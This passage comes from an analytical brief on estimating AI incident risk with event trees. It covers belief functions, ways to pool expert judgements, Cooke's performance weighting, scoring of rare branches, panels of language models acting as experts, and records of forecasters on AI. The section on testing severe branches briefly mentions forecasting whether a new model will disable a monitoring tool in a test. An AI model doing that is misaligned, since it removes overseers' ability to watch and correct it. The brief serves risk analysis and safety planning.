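Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility aren't always lower and upper bounds on a branch's probability, especially after an analyst combines conflicting evidence. In one of the brief's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe, and the analyst counts the rest of each expert's answer as certainty that none will happen. Dempster's rule, which treats the experts as independent sources of evidence, gives both a Belief and a Plausibility of 0.042. Yager's rule treats their conflict as ignorance and gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. If the analyst instead counts the rest as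 ignorance, both rules give a Belief of 0.32 and a Plausibility of 1.

Dempster's result could be badly misleading for a branch probability. If one engineer says that a top-level incident escapes 15% of the time and another says 20%, either estimate would justify buying the safeguard, but Dempster's result, a q of 0.042, would not. An interval from 0.15 to 0.20 would represent their disagreement better. When experts are interpreting the same evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which would give about 0.17 here.

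Lohn acknowledges that the combination rules can produce paradoxical results and that people may state Belief and Plausibility less accurately than probabilities, which they have more practice stating. But the brief's practical advice, which doesn't depend on those rules, is to keep asking for a probability and also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the event. If the experts' range for a branch includes the switching value, their answers could show whether the range is wide because the evidence conflicts or because there is hardly any.

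## Combining experts and testing their calibration

When several experts fill in the same tree, the analyst has to merge their answers. Suppose two experts judge two barriers in a row. One thinks the first barrier fails with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.9, while the other thinks the reverse. If the analyst averages each branch and then multiplies, the chance that both barriers fail is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the analyst instead multiplies each expert's numbers and then averages the products, the chance is 0.09.

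The experts agree about how often an incident gets past both barriers and disagree only about which barrier is weak. The average of the products is correct if one expert is right about both barriers and the analyst can't tell which. The product of the averages is defensible if being right about one barrier doesn't make an expert more likely to be right about the other, for example because different people answered at each node. The four combinations of estimates are then equally likely, and their products (0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81) average 0.25.

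Experts who picture a whole incident usually give linked answers, so averaging complete paths is the safer default. SaferAI's simulations do this by keeping each expert's answers together. The averaged paths still fit in a single tree, with 0.5 at the first branch and 0.09/0.5 = 0.18 at the second. The 0.18 is a weighted average of 0.9 and 0.1, in which the expert who expected the first barrier to fail counts nine times as much as the other. That expert gets more weight because an incident reaches the second branch only if the first barrier has failed, which is evidence for their view.

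### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

At a single branch, the analyst can average the experts' probabilities, or average their log-odds and convert the result back to a probability. The two methods give similar results when the experts nearly agree, but otherwise the choice of method can create or remove a trend across severity levels, as in this invented example.

| Chance that a barrier fails | Minor incident | Catastrophic incident |
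|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 4% | 0.5% |
| Expert 2 | 6% | 40% |
| Average of the probabilities | 5% | 20% |
| Average of the log-odds | 4.9% | 5.5% |

If we average the experts' probabilities, the barrier fails four times as often in catastrophic incidents. Averaging their log-odds instead makes the failure probability appear almost constant across severity levels, although neither expert believes it is constant.

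Averaging log-odds suits experts who have the same evidence and whose answers scatter around the truth by similar factors. With this method, if new evidence multiplies every expert's odds by three, the analyst gets the same result whether they update before or after averaging. Averaging probabilities suits experts with rival theories, one of which is probably right. In the table, Expert 1 may think a catastrophe attracts enough help to contain it, while Expert 2 may think it overwhelms the responders. In that case, the average of 20% is better for calculating expected loss, and the analyst should report the disagreement alongside it.

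Averaging the ends of the experts' ranges is a common mistake. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of two experts with 90% ranges of 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range but very unlikely according to both. Combining the full distributions keeps both experts' ranges as possibilities.

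### Cooke's classical model

So far, every expert has counted equally. Roger Cooke's *classical model*, which dates from the 1980s, gives more weight to experts who do well on *seed questions*, which are questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. In one study at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. A company could ask how many of 300 past attempts to restore a backup took longer than two days.

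For each question, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If sᵢ is the share of N true answers that fell in interval i and pᵢ is the expected share, the mismatch is

D = 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large. The model approximates this probability using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. In an invented example, an expert with 1, 4, 4 and 1 of ten answers in the four intervals scores about 0.83, while an overconfident expert with 3, 2, 2 and 3 scores about 0.002.

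The *information score* is higher for narrower ranges. It measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is compared with a flat one covering the panel's whole range, and doubling it corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% range. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the calibration and information scores. Calibration affects the weights much more, because information scores within a panel usually differ by a small factor, while calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands. In the usual version of the model, experts below a calibration cut-off get no weight, and the analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score.

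### Whether the weights improve forecasts

Comparing performance weights with equal weights on the same questions used to set the performance weights would favour the performance weights. Colson and Cooke (2017) avoided this in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* by calculating the weights from 80% of each study's seed questions and testing them on the rest, for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. With more studies, Cooke and colleagues found that they did better in 42 of 49, which would happen by chance less than once in a million times.

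The advantage of performance weights came from narrower ranges. Out of sample, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, where a perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5. Narrower ranges are a doubtful benefit for catastrophic incidents, because experts get no feedback on them.

Cooke and colleagues also compared single best estimates. The simple average of the experts' medians was typically 1.46 times as far from the truth as the median of an equally weighted combination of their distributions, and 1.65 times as far as the median of the best performance-weighted combination. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for full distributions, and weighting by performance reduced the remaining error by only about 12%.

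The weights can work only if some experts are consistently better than others. To test this, Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among each panel's members 1,000 times. If differences in performance were due to luck, the real panel's average calibration score should have exceeded those of 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Experts' skill therefore seems to persist across questions in the same field, though Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

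Critics have questioned both the tests and the scores. Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time and found that performance weights won in nine of 14 studies, which is not statistically significant. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in a set of 28 studies, but not when they expanded the set to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that removing questions one at a time biases the test against performance weights, because removing a question an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight just before the test on that question. Their own test avoids this bias, but it still scores the weights by the product of calibration and information that the model tries to maximise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises earlier comparisons for using this score. Performance weights also did better on an independent measure.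 In a separate analysis of older studies, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of out-of-sample predictions.

The small number of seed questions is a harder problem. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgments, while most studies have about ten seed questions. In an ice-sheet study with 16 questions, each of seven experts could receive all the weight or none, depending on which three questions Cooke and colleagues left out.

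Related seed questions make this worse, since one misunderstanding can cause errors in several answers. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) reports simulations in which 25.5% of well-calibrated experts scored below 0.05 at one level of dependence, although only about 5% should. Performance weights without a cut-off still reduced forecast errors by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights, while those with an optimised cut-off gained little or nothing because they relied on one or two experts. For an AI event tree, performance weights without a cut-off therefore seem the best way to use a short test, with equal weights as a check.

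### Scoring branches that rarely come up

For yes-or-no events, analysts usually measure accuracy with a *scoring rule*. The *Brier score* is (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The *logarithmic score* is −ln of the probability the expert gave to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, and under both rules experts do best on average by reporting the probability they actually believe. If the true probability is p, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², which is smallest when f = p.

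The two rules score forecasts of rare events differently. If a catastrophe happens, an expert who gave it a 5% probability gets a Brier score of 0.90, and one who gave it 0.1% gets 1.00, which is only slightly worse. Their logarithmic scores are 3.0 and 6.9. The logarithmic score is therefore more useful where the difference between 5% and 0.1% matters, although it becomes infinite if even one event happens that the expert had given 0%.

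Neither total tests calibration on its own, so analysts also need to group similar forecasts and compare their probabilities with how often the events happened. Colson and Cooke point out that someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads gets the same total Brier score from 100 heads as from 50 heads and 50 tails.

The logarithmic score suits event trees because the score for a path is the sum of the scores for its branches. In the PocketOS tree, the path "not detected, not contained" has a probability of 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 and a score of 1.71, with 1.20 from detection and 0.51 from containment. Branches on other paths add nothing, so an expert could have given them any probability without penalty. Prediction markets have the same difficulty with conditional questions, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that they have to refund bets when the condition doesn't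 come true. The forecasting site Metaculus hosts a series, based on the conditional trees of McCaslin and colleagues, that runs until July 2100.

Even when a branch does come up, testing its probability takes many cases. Suppose an expert says that a barrier fails 5% of the time, but the true figure is 10%. The chance of seeing no failures in 20 cases is then 12%, and it would be 36% if the expert were right, so a record without failures does little to show which figure is right. By a standard calculation, it takes about 150 cases to detect the error 80% of the time while wrongly rejecting a true 5% only one time in twenty. In 150 cases, the expected number of failures is 7.5 if the true figure is 5% and 15 if it is 10%.

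The 150 cases include only incidents in which the branch's condition occurred. In the invented figures for PocketOS, detection fails in 30% of incidents, so testing a containment branch that follows an undetected command would take 500 incidents, or 25 years at 20 incidents a year. If only 1% of incidents had catastrophic potential, testing the same branch at that level would take 2,500 years.

### Panels of language models

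A panel of language models can answer many more questions than human experts have time for, but it can't supply the missing cases. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave a model five professional profiles, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. In the full procedure, these simulated experts go through the rounds of a Delphi study, and another copy of the model summarises their answers. Unlike SaferAI's simulated panel, this one also answered questions with known answers.

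Those questions concerned three cybersecurity benchmarks with published success rates for 10 to 23 AI agents each. Lorenz and Fritz hid one result at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the others. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and results was 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the other agents' average success rate gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the panel predicted a success rate of 30%, for example, the true average was usually within a few points of that. This test used only one round of answers, so it evaluates the models' estimates and not the Delphi procedure.

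The ranges were much less reliable, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Most of the accuracy depended on knowing the agents' names, and describing the benchmark without them barely helped. On two benchmarks, the correlation without any names was negative. The models seem to have relied heavily on what they knew about particular AI systems, and they would have no such knowledge of a barrier in an unprecedented incident. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden agent did better than every agent the panel had seen. Estimating a catastrophic branch from minor incidents requires the same kind of extrapolation.

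Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three human studies, including SaferAI's ransomware study. In that one, the new simulated panels, like SaferAI's own, matched the human experts better on probabilities than on quantities. Their ransom estimates were too low because most of the simulated experts ignored a condition in the question, a mistake that matters in any event tree. The question asked for the payment given that the victim pays. The briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 from those who do, and four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two to get $165,000 per successful attack. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers were within 6% of the human median. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute had also found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than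 on ordinary ones, though that test was about a year old by then.

Agreement within such a panel is weak evidence. In the first round of the ransomware study, different profiles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, and the same profile on different models differed by 4.8. After the revision, the profiles differed by 0.5 points, while the models still differed by 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty from the first round and from disagreement between models. Analysts who use several models could also weight them by performance. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found that Cooke's weights helped most when the group included unreliable models, and that simple averages did well when all the models were strong.

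### How accurate forecasters have been about AI

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced the forecasts of catastrophe and extinction, also included short-term questions. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, and far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either.

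Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

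The four outcomes aren't independent, because the same advances in language models lie behind all of them, so the superforecasters' errors may amount to one large mistake. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. The forecasters overestimated some other technologies, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and far more capture of carbon dioxide from the air than the world achieved.

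A more recent survey had a similar result. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader noted in a comment on the post that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved, and that earlier models had already solved three between them.

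### From minor incidents to catastrophes

In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and their beliefs about existential risk. Analysts therefore can't use the track record so far to decide whether the experts' 12% or the superforecasters' 2.13% is the better estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The test was limited, with 38 questions over about three years and a group whose members differed little in skill.

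AI forecasters raise the same issue. In Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems, but the margin was not statistically significant. Good Judgment points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the questions resolved so far on another leaderboard are mostly the ones with the shortest horizons. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison, but its point about horizons is still valid.

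Cooke's data show that skill carries over between similar questions, so good calibration on small deletions is a reason to trust an expert about slightly larger ones. Estimates at the catastrophic level may require different knowledge, such as how governments and cloud providers would respond if thousands of companies lost their data at the same time.

A calibration test on minor incidents is more useful for deciding whose estimates of catastrophes to discount than for deciding whose to trust, because failing it is stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all experts would be reliable about catastrophes, and that 90% of the reliable experts and 60% of the unreliable ones pass the test. Passing then raises the chance that an expert is reliable from 50% to 60%, while failing lowers it to 20%.

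### Testing severe branches indirectly

Near misses provide some evidence at high severity levels. If a mistaken command threatens a hospital's live records and the third barrier stops it, the incident has tested the first two branches at that level of potential severity. An analyst can score the experts on those branches even though nobody was harmed, provided the company records such cases whether or not they attract attention.

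Exercises can test a branch whose condition rarely occurs. A company could simulate losing the data of one customer, then a hundred, then ten thousand, and ask its experts to forecast the recovery time before each exercise. The results would show whether the experts are right about how containment changes with scale, the judgement that the constant-probability assumption replaces. However, recovery may be easier in an exercise than in a real incident.

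Experts can also forecast intermediate steps that will resolve within a year or two, such as whether a new model will disable a monitoring tool in a test, or how long a cloud provider's next large outage will last. These forecasts test the reasoning behind the probability of a severe branch. If an expert thinks large incidents are easy to contain because providers respond quickly, the expert should revise that estimate after a series of slow responses.

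A final check needs no events at all. The analyst asks for a direct estimate of a path's probability, preferably before the expert gives the branches, and compares it with their product. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes a similar check on a final outcome U that depends on an earlier event O:

P(U) = P(O) P(U | O) + P(not O) P(U | not O).

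In the essay's example, someone who first puts U at 10% arrives at 13% after thinking through the two cases. According to the essay, such a gap is a sign that considering O taught the person something, so the numbers don't have to match.

In the PocketOS tree, an expert might give 0.30 and 0.60 for the two branches, which means 18% of incidents go both undetected and uncontained, but estimate that share directly as only 5%. The second branch would have to be about 0.17 to match the direct estimate. The expert may have pictured backups on an ordinary day when giving the 5%, and backups after an undetected deletion when giving the 0.60. The analyst should ask which picture is right before changing either number, and repeat the check at each severity level, because an expert who is consistent about small incidents may not be consistent about large ones. Consistent answers can still be inaccurate.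 An expert who answers 0.03 and 0.06 for the branches and 0.0018 for the path passes the check even if both barriers fail half the time.
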